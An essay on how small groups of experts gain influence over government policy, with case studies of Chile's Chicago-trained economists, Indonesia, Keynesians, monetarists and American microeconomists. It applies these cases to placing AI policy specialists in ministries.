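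In an essay published alongside Dahlerup's, Sandra Grey suggests that the share needed depends on the outcome sought. With 15% of seats, women might be able to change what a parliament debates, but they might need 40% to pass new policies. In New Zealand's parliament, debate on child care and parental leave increased after 1984, when women ceased to be a token presence there, but many policies favourable to women passed only about 20 years after women first held 15% of the seats. Grey also found more hostility to feminism in parliament once women held around 30% of seats, so a larger minority may be more threatening as well as more influential.

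*Analysing Women's Substantive Representation* (Childs and Krook, 2009) focuses on critical actors, the legislators who start policy proposals or encourage others to act, however few they are. In Granovetter's terms, they have low thresholds. One example is Christine McCafferty, a British backbench MP who spent three years campaigning for a lower tax on sanitary products. She submitted three parliamentary motions, raised the matter with the prime minister and the chancellor, and gave a radio interview that one of the chancellor's advisers happened to hear. The government cut the tax in 2000. Childs and Krook think progress would have been highly unlikely without her.

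McCafferty also needed the adviser to listen and the chancellor to be willing, and a Treasury minister who favoured the cut worked out the details. If these three had been hostile, her campaign might have left little trace. Childs and Krook acknowledge that researchers will mostly have to identify critical actors afterwards and that failed efforts are harder to reconstruct. The idea of critical actors explains how a few people can matter, but it doesn't help a funder predict who those people will be.

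Groups can also be critical actors, though their members can face retaliation. In 1976, 18 of Sweden's 36 female Social Democratic MPs introduced a motion for compulsory paternity leave without their party's approval. Parliament rejected the motion, but that autumn the party added a month of leave for fathers to its programme. Senior figures then tried and failed to remove two of the women from their seats. Officials who defy a minister this way generally have less protection than MPs.

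### From groups of equals to a ministry

None of these studies measured a ministry or established what number or share of specialists one would need. Applying their percentages to a ministry also requires choosing which group to count as the whole. Suppose a ministry of 4,000 people employs 12 AI specialists. They are 0.3% of the staff, far below every threshold in this literature. But if three of them are on a 12-person team drafting an AI bill, they are a quarter of that team.

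Where the ministry puts its specialists could therefore matter more than how many it has. If it puts one of its 12 specialists on each of twelve 12-person teams, each specialist makes up about 8% of a team. If it puts three on each of four teams, they make up 25% of those teams, but the other eight teams have none. Childs and Krook make a similar point about parliaments, where women may be a small minority in the chamber but a larger one on a committee that shapes policy.

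This flexibility is also a reason for suspicion, because almost any cohort makes up 25% of some group. The share should be measured against the group whose members influence one another and decide the matter in question. A drafting team may be that group for the wording of a clause, but it does not decide whether there will be a bill.

Centola and colleagues suggest that their results may apply to organisations, where membership is clear and colleagues reward each other for coordinating. Some of a ministry's work fits that description. Officials develop shared habits about what to call a risk, which questions a briefing should answer and what evidence to request from a developer, and they follow these habits partly because everyone else does. A few specialists who always ask for a model's test results could plausibly lead their colleagues to expect them too. On Hall's scale, such changes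 would mostly affect the settings of policy instruments and sometimes the instruments themselves.

The comparison is much weaker for the aims of policy. Centola and his colleagues tested a theory about people with equal power, and the volunteers in their game were paid only for choosing the same name as their partners, whatever the name was. A ministry has ranks, so the minister can keep licensing of frontier AI out of the bill even if all 12 drafters want it, or get it into the draft even if most of them have doubts. The minister also answers to people who never hear the drafters' arguments, including party colleagues and voters.

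Vetoes reduce the effect of persuasion further. Suppose, for illustration, that a proposal needs approval from four offices, and each independently approves it 80% of the time. The probability that all four approve is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If specialists persuade their own office to approve every time, the probability rises only to 0.8³, or about 51%. To raise it much more, they would need colleagues in the other offices or a minister who can overrule those offices.

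## A case study: Chicago-trained economists in Chile

In Chile, about a dozen economists wrote most of a programme that within a few years had replaced both the goals and the instruments of economic policy, a third-order change on Hall's scale. But they made this change under a military dictatorship, which had removed most of the people who could have blocked it.

### How the cohort formed

In the 1950s most Chilean economists, including many on the right, thought a poor country should protect its industries from imports and let the state plan investment. The United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America, based in Santiago, promoted these ideas. According to the Chilean journalist Daniel Matamala, American officials saw them as a Cold War threat. Albion Patterson, who represented a US aid agency in Chile, wanted to train economists differently.

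Patterson approached Theodore Schultz, who headed economics at the University of Chicago, and in 1955 or 1956 (accounts differ) Chicago signed an agreement with the Catholic University in Santiago. The US government paid for much of it. Inkstick's *Chile's Chicago Boys* reports that Schultz had $875,000 in US government grants, and that the first Chilean students left for Chicago in September 1956. The original aim was modest. Sergio de Castro, an early graduate who became finance minister, recalls that the Catholic University wanted at least four full-time professors with rigorous training in economics (de Castro 1992, *Prólogo*, his preface to the programme the group later wrote).

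Matamala counts 26 students who trained at Chicago between 1956 and 1964. Montes, in *Friedman's two visits to Chile in context*, puts the total at almost a hundred, apparently over a longer period, but notes that only six had earned a Chicago doctorate in economics by 1973. Those who came home took over the Catholic University's economics school and began to change its teaching in 1958. The school gave them salaries, a shared workplace and a supply of new students during the years when no government wanted their advice. Arnold Harberger, the Chicago professor who had looked after them as students, had married a Chilean and kept in touch with them for decades.

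The training didn't give all of them the same politics. Ricardo Ffrench-Davis, one of the six with a doctorate, belonged to the centrist Christian Democrats and became a critic of the dictatorship's economic policies. The "Chicago Boys" who changed policy were the graduates who agreed with one another and were willing to work for the regime. Anyone who looks only at them will overestimate how much agreement the training produced.

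### The programme before and after the coup

In 1967 and 1968 the economists taught a course for leading businessmen, who then invited them to help write a programme for Jorge Alessandri, the right's candidate in the 1970 presidential election. They proposed opening the economy to trade, freeing prices, simplifying taxes, creating a capital market and reforming pensions. De Castro presented the plan to Alessandri's advisers between April and June 1970. The businessmen running the campaign said they agreed with it but wanted much slower reform, which the economists thought would fail. Alessandri told both sides that their differences were mostly a matter of words. De Castro admits he never found out how much of the plan Alessandri had accepted.

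Alessandri lost to the socialist Salvador Allende, whose government took over much of the economy. The state's holding company owned 46 firms in 1970 and controlled 488 firms and 19 banks by 1973, when inflation reached 606%. The economists had returned to the university, and as conditions worsened they began a new text. Five of them drew up the outline, and seven more joined as permanent members early in 1973. Another four attended when the group discussed their subjects. From March they generally met one evening a week, and later more often. They argued at length over who should own the land, the banks and the mines, but on some of these points they settled on a single position because they thought a range of options would only cause confusion.

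This second text, 189 pages long, is known as *El ladrillo*, "the brick". The Alessandri campaign saw the earlier plan, although histories sometimes say it rejected *El ladrillo*. The published edition, Centro de Estudios Públicos' *El Ladrillo* (1992), has chapters on trade, prices, money, taxes, capital markets, pensions, education, farming and industry. Its introductory pages explain that the plan seeks the best technical solutions and sets aside any political restrictions that might exist when the policy began. They also warn that applying only part of the plan could cause serious distortions. A plan for frontier AI that set aside political restrictions and warned against partial adoption would probably be rejected in parliamentary committee.

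The chapters on housing, public works and mining are missing from the document because the drafts were still on the typist's desk on 11 September 1973, when the armed forces overthrew Allende. Later that month the state planning office added a presentation and distributed about 200 numbered copies.

How much the authors knew about the coup is disputed. De Castro says that only one of them was in touch with the navy, and that the others were astonished to learn that the junta had their text. The Brooklyn Rail's *The Ratline, Neoliberalism, and the New Right in Chile* (2026), a left-wing essay, dismisses this account as laughable. It cites the economist Sebastian Edwards, an admirer of Harberger, who concluded that a retired naval officer had requested the draft and that at least some of the authors knew it was for officers considering a coup. Rolf Lüders, another Chicago graduate and later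 a minister, thought the coup could not have happened without a programme of this kind. If he was right, the text helped make the coup possible as well as supplying policies for the government that followed.

### From advisers to ministers

De Castro became an adviser at the economics ministry three days after the coup. The junta soon lifted price controls, began returning nationalised companies to private owners and dismissed about 200,000 public employees. But its members disagreed about longer-term policy. Some officers, including the air force commander, General Leigh, wanted to keep industry protected and give workers' associations a role in running pension funds. Milton Friedman, the best-known of the Chicago economists, recalled that the generals did little with the programme for a year and a half.

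In July 1974 Jorge Cauas, a Christian Democrat with a master's degree from Columbia, became finance minister. Inflation for that year was still 369%, copper was cheap and oil was expensive. By April 1975 Chicago graduates held the main economic posts, with de Castro as economy minister. On 24 April the government announced drastic cuts in public spending to bring inflation down, which became known as the "shock treatment". At the end of 1976 de Castro succeeded Cauas as finance minister.

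Montes shows that Chilean officials, mainly Chicago graduates, had already drafted a shock treatment when Friedman visited Chile in March 1975. Many accounts credit Friedman with the plan because he recommended a shock treatment to General Pinochet, the head of the junta, in a meeting of about 45 minutes. At the beginning of April, a magazine reported that a shock treatment was coming and that it would be milder than what Friedman and his companions proposed. Friedman's visit probably made the decision easier to defend.

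GDP fell by 12.9% in 1975. It then grew by an average of 8% a year from 1976 to 1980, partly because the economy had so much lost output to recover. The government cut tariffs from a maximum of 94% to a uniform 10%. In 1979 it changed labour law to weaken the unions, and in 1980 it decreed that workers would pay 10% of their income into individual pension accounts run by private companies.

### The 1982 crisis and after

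In 1979 the government also fixed the exchange rate, expecting inflation to fall to the level abroad. Inflation fell too slowly, which left the currency overvalued, while banks and business groups ran up large foreign debts. De Castro defended the fixed rate until Pinochet made him resign in April 1982. By 1983, according to Faro UDD (2026), a centre at Chile's Universidad del Desarrollo, GDP was 13% lower than two years before and unemployment in Santiago had approached 23%. Matamala gives a fall of 15% and unemployment above 30%. The higher unemployment figure may include people on emergency work schemes.

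Four finance ministers followed in about three years. The government gave aid to private companies, restored some tariffs and regulated banks more strictly, but it did not go back to state planning. According to City Journal, a pro-market magazine drawing on Edwards's history *The Chile Project*, this was because the Chicago graduates who replaced those Pinochet had dismissed were just as committed to free markets but more pragmatic about how to get there. Lüders was one of them. A group with only a few qualified members could not have supplied these replacements.

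Pinochet left the presidency in 1990. The centre-left governments that followed kept the open economy, the encouragement of private investment and the independent central bank. They also signed trade agreements and raised taxes modestly to pay for social spending. In *¿Necesitamos un nuevo Ladrillo?*, Waissbluth (2011), who supported the centre-left coalition, writes that *El ladrillo* describes the Chile of 2006 in extraordinary detail. *The Legacy of the Pinochet Regime*, a review by economists, finds that the private sector's role kept growing at the expense of the public sector in the decades after democracy returned.

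Some of this persistence was deliberate. José Piñera, the minister who promoted the pension reform, told the junta in a secret session that workers with their own accounts would want a responsible finance minister and strike less. The accounts are an example of the tools Hirschman and Berman describe. Even if a new government dismissed every Chicago graduate, it would still have to consider millions of voters with private accounts.

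In October 2019 more than a million people protested against inequality and the privileges of the elite, and some of their graffiti said "Bye, Chicago". Chile then elected a convention to write a new constitution and, in 2021, a left-wing president, Gabriel Boric, who had promised to bury the economic model. Edwards blames the backlash mostly on corruption and collusion scandals, but also on the reforms' origin in a dictatorship. He also thinks the Chicago Boys assumed that good results would speak for themselves, so they never developed a moral case for their reforms. Growth had also slowed, and *Policy Changes and Growth Slowdown* (Toni, Paniagua and Órdenes, 2024) describes the years since 2014 as a lost decade. Despite the backlash, the constitution in force in 2026 is still largely Pinochet's, according to The Brooklyn Rail, and the president is José Antonio Kast, whose brother Miguel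 helped design the private pension system.

### Whether the policy worked

The Chicago Boys clearly changed policy, but whether this made Chileans better off is much less certain and depends heavily on which years one counts.

Critics measure economic performance from the coup onward. By Matamala's figures, the economy grew 2.9% a year during the dictatorship, which ranks Pinochet eighth for growth among the ten governments from 1958 to 2018, and unemployment averaged 18%. When he left office, 68% of Chileans were poor by the standard now in use. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything), was 0.57, among the highest in the world. Growth averaged 7.1% a year from 1990 to 1998, and poverty fell to 8.6% by 2017. Matamala concludes that the economic miracle came with democracy. A supporter could reply that the reforms took time to work, since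 the democratic governments kept most of them.

Neither side can settle this by looking at Chile alone, so economists have built a "synthetic Chile", a weighted average of other countries chosen to match Chile's economy before the change. Escalante's (2022) main version, in *The Influence of Pinochet on the Chilean Miracle*, is 53.2% Panama, 43.6% Uruguay and 3.2% Argentina. Chile's income per head was lower than this mixture's for about fifteen years after the coup and higher only from 1988. Escalante also notes that his Gini data begin in 1987, so they can't show how much inequality rose under the regime.

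The Archbridge Institute (2026), a pro-market think tank, describes research with nearly the opposite result. Using the same method with 82 possible comparison countries, it finds that the reforms had raised GDP per head by 30% by 1992 and 41% by 2019. But this research dates the reforms from 1982 and attributes Chile's worse performance than its synthetic twin before then to central planning by the military. De Castro had been a minister since April 1975, and the shock treatment, the tariff cuts and the private pensions all came before 1982. Starting in the year of the crash leaves the cohort's worst result out of its record and may count some of the recovery as a benefit of its policies.

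Ormeno and Korolev (2024), in *Synthetic Control Method with Pre-Trends*, give a reason to distrust both estimates. They pretended that the coup had happened in 1970 and found that Chile was already falling behind its synthetic version in 1972, when Allende was president. Some of the damage attributed to Pinochet may therefore have begun before him. When they drew on 87 countries and matched only the years from 1968 to 1972, the shortfall of the 1970s almost disappeared, but the best match was a mixture dominated by Niger, Nigeria, Kenya and the Bahamas. They don't trust this version much either. Inflation did fall a great deal, and the crash of 1982 was severe, but the method probably can't separate the effect of the reforms from the effects of Allende's crisis, the dictatorship and the later policies of elected governments.

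### Why the cohort got its way

The change in policy has five rival explanations: the trained people, the prepared text, the economic crisis, the military patrons and the repression of opponents. All five factors were present by 1975, but they arrived at different times. The table shows how the group scored on the six conditions at three dates.

| Condition | 1970 election | End of 1973 | From April 1975 |
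|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doctrine | Met | Met | Met |
| Prepared programme | Met, in an early version | Met, with a few chapters missing | Met |
| Posts with authority | Not met | Partly met: mostly advisers | Met: ministers and senior officials |
| Political sponsor | Not met: the campaign wanted slower reform | Partly met: the junta was divided | Met: Pinochet |
| Opening | Partly met: an election | Met: the coup and 606% inflation | Met: persistent inflation and a world recession |
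| Staying power | Partly met: a university department | Partly met: the same department | Met: replacements after 1982 and lasting institutions |
| What followed | No reform | Some prices freed and firms returned | New instruments and new goals |

In 1970 the economists, their doctrine and a usable programme were already in place, but they achieved nothing. By the end of 1973 the economists had a finished text, the country was in a severe crisis, and the government had closed Congress and was killing its opponents, yet they got only part of what they wanted. The main changes between then and 1975 were that Pinochet backed them and gave them the decisive posts. This sequence fits well with Löblová's emphasis on demand from those in power.

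Pinochet may have chosen the economists because he already wanted their policies. That seems unlikely in the first year, because the junta had no clear economic strategy and some of its members favoured the opposite approach. By 1975, eighteen months of high inflation had discredited the alternative, so he may have chosen the economists' plan because it was the only complete one he had. The text would then deserve some credit for making his decision possible, though it did not cause it.

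Repression helps explain the speed and extent of the reforms, because nobody could organise a strike against the shock treatment or vote against the pension decree. A democratic Chile would probably have opened its economy eventually, as many countries did after 1991, but later, less completely and with more compensation for those who lost by it. Repression does not explain the content of the policy. Several South American countries had military governments at the time, and Montes writes that Chile's armed forces had no clear plan of their own.

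Business interests are another possible cause. Two conglomerates, BHC and Cruzat-Larraín, had close ties to the economists and gained from rapid liberalisation. Juan Villarzú, who co-wrote *El ladrillo* and became the regime's budget director, says influential businessmen often discussed the reforms with policymakers. The large financial groups also set up pension companies as soon as the law allowed. This looks like capture, although The Brooklyn Rail, which is hostile to the reforms, says de Castro and Miguel Kast acted from conviction and made no direct personal gains. Both explanations can be true, because officials can sincerely favour policies that make other people a lot of money, who will then resist them less.

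### Expert influence under a dictatorship

Chile was politically receptive to the economists partly because the regime had killed, jailed or exiled those who would have objected. Montes cites official figures of 3,197 people killed, including 1,102 who disappeared, and estimates that about 180,000 had to leave the country. Escalante reports that an official commission documented 38,254 political prisoners who were tortured. The ethical objection is that the economists knew this and accepted it to get their policies through. De Castro said in 1976 that only an authoritarian government could guarantee a person's effective freedom.

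Some of their teachers were just as untroubled. Bunk's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered On Augusto Pinochet's Dictatorship* quotes the Chicago economist Gary Becker, who was proud that his Chilean students were willing to work for a "cruel dictator". Harberger said that almost any Asian country of the period had far more human rights violations.

Defenders of the economists usually argue that the regime would have repressed people anyway, and that good economic advice at least spared them further inflation. Friedman pointed out that he had advised communist governments too. He lectured in Chile on the fragility of freedom, and he later wrote that the junta denied people their liberties. This defence is reasonable for a visitor who gives advice on inflation, but weaker for ministers who served for years and whose programme depended on the repression, as the labour laws did.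 It also assumes that competent economists did not help the regime survive. Rumié Rojo (2019) argues in *Chicago Boys en Chile* that technocrats have often helped to legitimise the regimes they serve.

Rumié Rojo also explains why experts and soldiers may get along. Both tend to regard political bargaining as inefficient or corrupt, and both think the most competent person should decide. To an expert tired of committees, needing only one general's approval can look like a great improvement. In the earlier example, where any of four offices could block a proposal, needing only one approval would almost double its chance of success.

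The same arrangement makes influence fragile and mistakes more damaging. De Castro's career as a minister ended when one man withdrew his support. No opposition party or free press could challenge him on the fixed exchange rate before it failed, though democracies have also defended bad exchange rates for too long. Because the reformers never had to persuade the public, opponents could still call the reforms illegitimate almost fifty years later. Escalante (2025) credits Chile's growth to a credible commitment to limit government predation, which elected governments kept reinforcing. If so, the policies lasted because elected governments that could have repealed them chose not to.

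### Indonesia's Berkeley economists

Indonesia under Suharto is the closest parallel. In the 1950s and 1960s the Ford Foundation, an American charity, paid for young economists from the University of Indonesia to study in the United States, several at Berkeley. They came back to run their faculty, as the Chileans had, and some also taught at the army's staff college, so senior officers knew them personally. Suharto took power in 1965 and 1966, as the army and its allies killed at least half a million people by most estimates. He made the economists his advisers and soon put them in charge of the planning agency and the finance ministry. Inflation was above 600% in 1966, and within about three years they had brought it down to ordinary levels.

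Indonesia had the same conditions as Chile: a university base, a small group with the same training, very high inflation and a military patron. The doctrine was different. The Indonesian economists believed in balanced budgets and foreign investment, but they also wrote five-year plans and left large state companies in place. So the shared conditions seem to explain whether a group gets its way better than they explain which policies it will want. Two famous successes can't show how often such groups fail under these conditions, particularly as both came from dictatorships with runaway inflation.

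Indonesia shows more clearly than Chile that economists' influence can depend on how much a ruler needs them, because Suharto's need for his economists rose and fell while many of the same people stayed in office. Oil revenue soared in the 1970s, so he could afford the expensive state industries that the economists' rivals wanted, and the economists lost influence. After oil prices fell in the 1980s, he turned to them again, and they opened up trade and banking.

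## Case studies: economists in the British and American governments

Economists also changed policy in Britain and the United States, where their opponents could vote, strike and publish. It generally took them longer than in Chile, and they rarely got everything they wanted. AI safety researchers who join a democratic government would also face elections every few years and colleagues who can stay in government longer than they do.

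### Keynesians in Washington and London

Before the Depression of the 1930s, most governments thought they should balance their budgets and let business recover from a slump on its own. John Maynard Keynes argued in his *General Theory* (1936) that an economy could stay depressed for years because people and firms were spending too little, and that the government should then borrow and spend to make up the difference. Sweden and the United States were already trying something like this. Britain, where Keynes lived and regularly advised official committees, did not adopt this approach until the Second World War.

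Weir and Skocpol (1985), in *State Structures and the Possibilities for “Keynesian” Responses to the Great Depression*, tried to explain why. According to a summary by Bengtsson (2015), in *Keynesianism i Storbritannien, USA och Sverige på 1930-talet*, they looked at whether the main government agencies were open or closed to new thinking, and at how each state normally brought in experts. They ruled out strong labour movements as the explanation because Britain had strong unions and a well-organised Labour Party. Having people with the right ideas wasn't a sufficient explanation either, since Britain had Keynes.

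Sweden had long made policy through commissions of experts, officials and party politicians. A commission on unemployment gave the Social Democrat Ernst Wigforss a chance to work out a new policy before his party needed it. His party had also spent the 1920s arguing about public works for the unemployed, while Labour argued about the level of unemployment benefit. For a party that already wanted useful public works, borrowing to fund them in a slump was a fairly small step. Swedish economists had early and lasting access to key government offices, so they could justify reforms one at a time, without a grand new theory or a partisan fight. Weir and Skocpol concede that most economists now credit Sweden's recovery more to the devaluation of its currency than to deficit spending, so the policy the Swedish economists got adopted may not have ended the slump.

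Keynesians also joined the American government early. Lauchlin Currie came to the Federal Reserve in 1934 and worked for its chairman, Marriner Eccles, a Utah banker who had independently reached conclusions similar to Keynes's. *When were we Keynesians* (Naked Keynesianism, 2013) recounts how, after a sharp recession in 1937 and 1938, they and their allies prevailed over the Treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, who wanted to cut the deficit. Other Keynesians worked in the Budget Bureau, the Commerce Department and the National Resources Planning Board. None of these offices controlled both taxes and spending, and Congress could overrule all of them. Congress cut off the planning board's money in 1943. A 1945 bill would have committed the government to full employment, but Congress weakened that commitment before passing the bill as the Employment Act of 1946. The act did give the Keynesians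 the Council of Economic Advisers, which can comment on a budget but has no power to write one.

The next high point was the tax cut of 1964, 26 years after Currie and Eccles had won their argument. Naked Keynesianism argues that even then Keynesian ideas never became common sense among American policymakers, but Marin says that presidents of both parties probably followed Keynesian policies until 1980. On either account, American Keynesians waited a long time for steady influence, and the policies they got relied more on tax cuts than on public works.

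In Britain the obstacle was the Treasury. Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky, in an essay republished by APR, says that the British Treasury has always seen its job as controlling government spending, whereas the American Treasury is one agency among others. Oliver and Pemberton's *Learning and Change in Twentieth-Century British Economic Policy* describes how Keynes and his followers won over younger academics, journalists, a pressure group and a few MPs in the late 1930s, and lobbied Treasury officials directly. The officials adopted the ideas they could use. By the end of the decade they were managing demand to some extent, helping depressed regions and controlling overseas investment, but they still believed in balanced budgets and did not accept responsibility for employment. These concessions may have delayed the larger change, because they made the old policy work a little better.

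During the war, the government needed to control most of the economy and prevent inflation, so it recruited Keynes, James Meade and other economists, and in 1941 it created the Economic Section, a permanent team of professional economists. That year's budget used national accounts, inspired by the *General Theory*, to estimate total spending and hold it down. In a 1944 white paper, the government promised "a high and stable level of employment", and in 1947 it first used its budget to steady the economy in peacetime. Officials then defended the new policy for a generation. In the 1950s they thought unemployment of 1.5 to 1.7% was high enough to require action. Alan Booth's *Britain in the 1950s* (2001) argues that many in the Treasury still opposed Keynesian policy, but that the Economic Section sidelined them for much of the decade, partly because professional economists had an advantage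 over generalist administrators.

Both countries fought the war and hired economists for it, so the war doesn't explain why Keynesian doctrine took hold faster in Britain. A plausible reason is where the economists worked within government. Once the British Treasury accepted the doctrine, it reached every department that needed money, whereas a Keynesian at the Federal Reserve had to win the argument again at the US Treasury, at the Budget Bureau and in Congress. But the comparison covers only two countries, and they differed in other ways. For example, a British government with a majority can usually pass its budget, while an American president often can't.

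For AI placements, this suggests that in a closed administration, a few people in the central office that reviews other departments' plans are probably more useful than many people in those departments, though they may wait years to get in. In an open and divided administration, specialists can start sooner, but they have to spread across several agencies and keep in touch with each other. They should also try to get at least one of their offices written into law. The Council of Economic Advisers was created by statute and still exists, while the planning board depended on money that Congress could withhold.

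Even from a central position, the Economic Section depended on others to carry out its ideas. Around 1960 it concluded that Britain needed faster growth as well as a steady economy, and it persuaded the Treasury. The government adopted a target of 4% growth a year and set up a National Economic Development Council to plan for it. Both main parties supported the idea, but other ministries, employers and unions had to carry it out, and the Trades Union Congress largely kept wages out of the planning. Oliver and Pemberton argue that these groups had no reason to give way, since Britain's slow relative decline never felt like an emergency. The government dropped the target during a currency crisis in 1966. The Economic Section had more authority in 1961 than in 1941 but achieved less, because Britain was no longer at war.

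### How monetarism came from outside

By the 1970s the Keynesians were the establishment. Their challengers, the monetarists, believed that inflation comes from letting the money supply grow too fast. They thought governments couldn't hold unemployment below a certain "natural" rate for long, and so should follow a fixed rule for money growth instead of constantly adjusting taxes and spending. The Conservative government elected in 1979 under Margaret Thatcher adopted much of this, and Hall uses it as his example of third-order change. The change came without an insider cohort, as Hall found that most government economists were about as Keynesian in 1979 as in 1970, and so were most British economists outside government.

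The change began when inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian forecasters hadn't expected because their models implied that one should fall as the other rose. The government then made several policy mistakes. In 1973 it underestimated inflation and agreed to cost-of-living pay rises that made it worse. The Treasury raised company taxes in March 1974 and had to offer emergency relief that autumn. In 1976 officials tried to lower the pound slightly and started a run on it, which ended with a loan from the International Monetary Fund and severe spending cuts. That year the Labour prime minister told his party that a government could no longer spend its way out of a recession.

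The Treasury lost its near monopoly on economic judgement. MPs made it publish its secret model of the economy, so outsiders could check its forecasts and produce their own. New research institutes opened, and City brokers hired more economists. Investors in government debt influenced policy more directly, because the government needed their confidence to borrow. William Rees-Mogg and Samuel Brittan, two influential journalists, argued for monetarism in the press, giving it far more prominence than it had among British economists.

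Thatcher and her ally Keith Joseph took up monetarism while in opposition. Hall thinks they sincerely wanted a solution to Britain's problems, but monetarism also gave them new arguments for the smaller state and weaker unions that Conservatives had long wanted. This supports Blinder's complaint that politicians use economics to justify what they already favour. Hall believes the collapse of Labour's wage policy in the strikes of early 1979 did more to win the Conservatives the election than monetarism's appeal did. Once in power, Thatcher put monetarists on the cabinet's economic committees, brought one in from outside as the Treasury's chief economic adviser, and promoted officials who were sympathetic or at least pliable.

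A worked-out doctrine made a difference. Edward Heath's Conservative government had also promised in 1970 to cut taxes, reduce inflation and shrink the state's role. Heath went back to spending when unemployment rose, while Thatcher refused to do so in a much worse recession. Hall argues that Heath had no economic theory to fall back on except the Keynesian one, in which the remedy for unemployment was more spending. Thatcher could explain to business groups demanding relief why she would refuse.

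Hall wrote that by 1982 the routines of the Treasury and the Bank of England had shifted decisively towards monetarism, but Oliver and Pemberton find little sign that either institution was ever seriously converted. Bank officials talked Thatcher out of monetary base control, a scheme for regulating the cash and reserves that support bank lending, and disappointed monetarists complained of sabotage. In *The Hollowing out of Monetarism*, Clift (2019) doubts that monetarism ever replaced Keynesian practice. He calls what happened "thwarted operationalisation", meaning that practical difficulties, a complicated policy process and half-convinced officials can turn an idea into something its originators wouldn't recognise.

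One difficulty was the government's choice of target. It promised to slow the growth of £M3, a measure that included cash and most bank deposits. It raised interest rates to do this, but higher rates made people keep more money in bank accounts, which increased £M3. The government had also abolished controls on moving money abroad and was freeing the banks to lend more, and both changes made the money supply harder to control. Inflation fell even though the government missed its targets. By the autumn of 1980 the recession was so deep that the government cut interest rates while £M3 was far above its limit.

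Clift adds that a study commissioned by Thatcher's own policy unit found that policy had been far too tight. Her adviser Alan Walters wrote in his diary that she insisted nobody should hear of this, least of all the Bank. By 1985 little remained of the strict targets.

The monetarists' complaint of sabotage has some merit, since officials argued against the policy from the beginning. But Bank economists had examined these targets in the late 1970s and found them unreliable, and they turned out to be mostly right. Thatcher's advisers might have chosen a better target with the help of a few colleagues who shared their aims and knew how the banking system worked. A government elected to control frontier AI could make the same mistake if it announced a strict limit that nobody knew how to measure.

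It is less clear how much of the change was permanent. Oliver and Pemberton argue that the money targets disappeared but a broader framework survived, in which governments put low inflation first and tried to reduce unemployment through training, incentives and weaker regulation. By the late 1990s Labour agreed with this approach. Clift emphasises that central bankers in both Britain and the United States went on using their judgement to cushion output and jobs. *Taking Off the Neoliberal Lens* also treats such active management as a continuity in American policy. On the evidence they give, politicians made a lasting change to the order of the goals, while officials decided which instruments to keep and discarded most of the monetarist ones within about five years.

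### Systems analysts and antitrust economists

American microeconomists took a slower route, which Elizabeth Popp Berman traces in her book *Thinking Like an Economist* and summarises in *Did economists move Democrats to the right?* (2022), a Niskanen Center podcast interview. She describes the economist's style of reasoning as roughly what a first-year student learns. Officials could use it without a doctorate, and it applied to hospitals as easily as to bombers.

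Systems analysis started at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force on how to defend the country at the lowest cost. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, heard about RAND's methods and brought in Charles Hitch, the head of its economics department, to run the Pentagon's budget. Until then the Army, Navy and Air Force had each prepared their own budgets. Hitch's team grouped spending by purpose. For instance, it put the Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's long-range bombers together because both were meant to deter a Soviet attack. Analysts could then use systems analysis to compare what each would achieve for the same money, and project the costs several years ahead. The budget process built around this analysis was called the planning-programming-budgeting system.

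For example, the Pentagon published estimates that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry and 800 would destroy about 77%. A general could still ask for the extra 400, but he now had to explain why destroying another 1% of Soviet industry justified them.

The system impressed President Johnson, and in 1965 he ordered agencies across the federal government to use it. Outside the Pentagon it worked badly. Most agencies had few people who could do the analysis. Agreeing on the purpose of a school or a welfare programme is also much harder than agreeing on the purpose of a bomber, and Congress kept approving money under the old headings. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971, and only the Pentagon kept its version.

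In 1971 the economists' effort would probably have looked like a failure, but many of the policy offices that agencies had set up to do the analysis stayed open. Universities had founded schools of public policy to train people for these offices, with microeconomics among the core courses. Congress created its own budget office in 1974. In Berman's account, this infrastructure mattered more than advice to any particular president.

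She compares two sets of environmental laws to show the effect. The clean air and water laws of the early 1970s set absolute goals and deliberately ignored cost. Their supporters feared that regulators would give way to industry, and thought this would be less likely if the law left regulators no trade-offs to make. The main feature of the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act was a market in permits to emit the pollution that causes acid rain. Legislators now saw pollution partly as a cost that companies should pay for, rather than simply as a wrong.

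Berman thinks economics had the most influence in antitrust, the laws against monopolies and anti-competitive mergers. Congress had written these laws in broad terms decades earlier, and judges and officials had used them to protect small firms and limit corporate power as well as to keep prices down. In 1965 Donald Turner became the first head of the Justice Department's antitrust division to hold a doctorate in economics. He hired economists as advisers, and in 1968 the division published guidelines on which mergers it would challenge. During the 1970s the division and the Federal Trade Commission gave economists more say over which cases to bring. William Baxter, a law professor who wanted antitrust to serve economic efficiency alone, took over the division under President Reagan and issued new guidelines in 1982.

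The two documents give different answers to the same case. Take a market with four firms that have 20% each and five that have 4% each, and suppose two of the small ones want to merge. The 1968 guidelines looked at the four largest firms, which here have 80% of the market. Where that figure was about 75% or more, the division would ordinarily challenge a merger of two firms with 4% each. The 1982 guidelines used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the market shares. Before the merger it is

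4 × 20² + 5 × 4² = 1,680,

and afterwards it is

4 × 20² + 8² + 3 × 4² = 1,712.

In a market at this level, the division was unlikely to object unless the index rose by at least 100. Here it rises by only 32, so the merger would probably go through.

Congress hadn't changed the law, but in practice its purpose had narrowed to economic efficiency. That looks like a third-order change. Hall found that smaller changes don't add up to new goals, but here they seem to have done so, over about seventeen years of appointments, guidelines and case selection. The change also depended on judges, some of whom had attended courses in economics, and on a president who wanted less regulation. Reagan, by Berman's description, used economics when it agreed with him and ignored it when it didn't, so he was receptive to Baxter's efficiency argument. Under a different president, the economists might have waited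 longer or got milder guidelines.

Berman is critical of the results, but she thinks governments in many countries would have become more quantitative in this period anyway, and that in the United States the tools happened to come from economics. If she is right, the economists may explain what form the change took better than why it happened.

### How an office creates demand for its own kind

The microeconomists' influence grew after their first sponsors left, because each office they set up gave other people a reason to hire microeconomists too. The process seems to work roughly as follows.

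1. A senior official gives a small team the right to review other people's plans, and the team asks for them in a particular form. Hitch's office wanted costs and effects for each purpose.
2. Units that can't supply this lose arguments, so they hire analysts with the same training to defend their plans. The armed services did this in the 1960s, although many officers disliked the new methods.
3. A wider rule, such as Johnson's order of 1965, makes agencies that have never met the original team need analysts too. There aren't enough of them.
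4. Universities set up degrees to fill the gap. They can do this only once they expect the jobs to continue.
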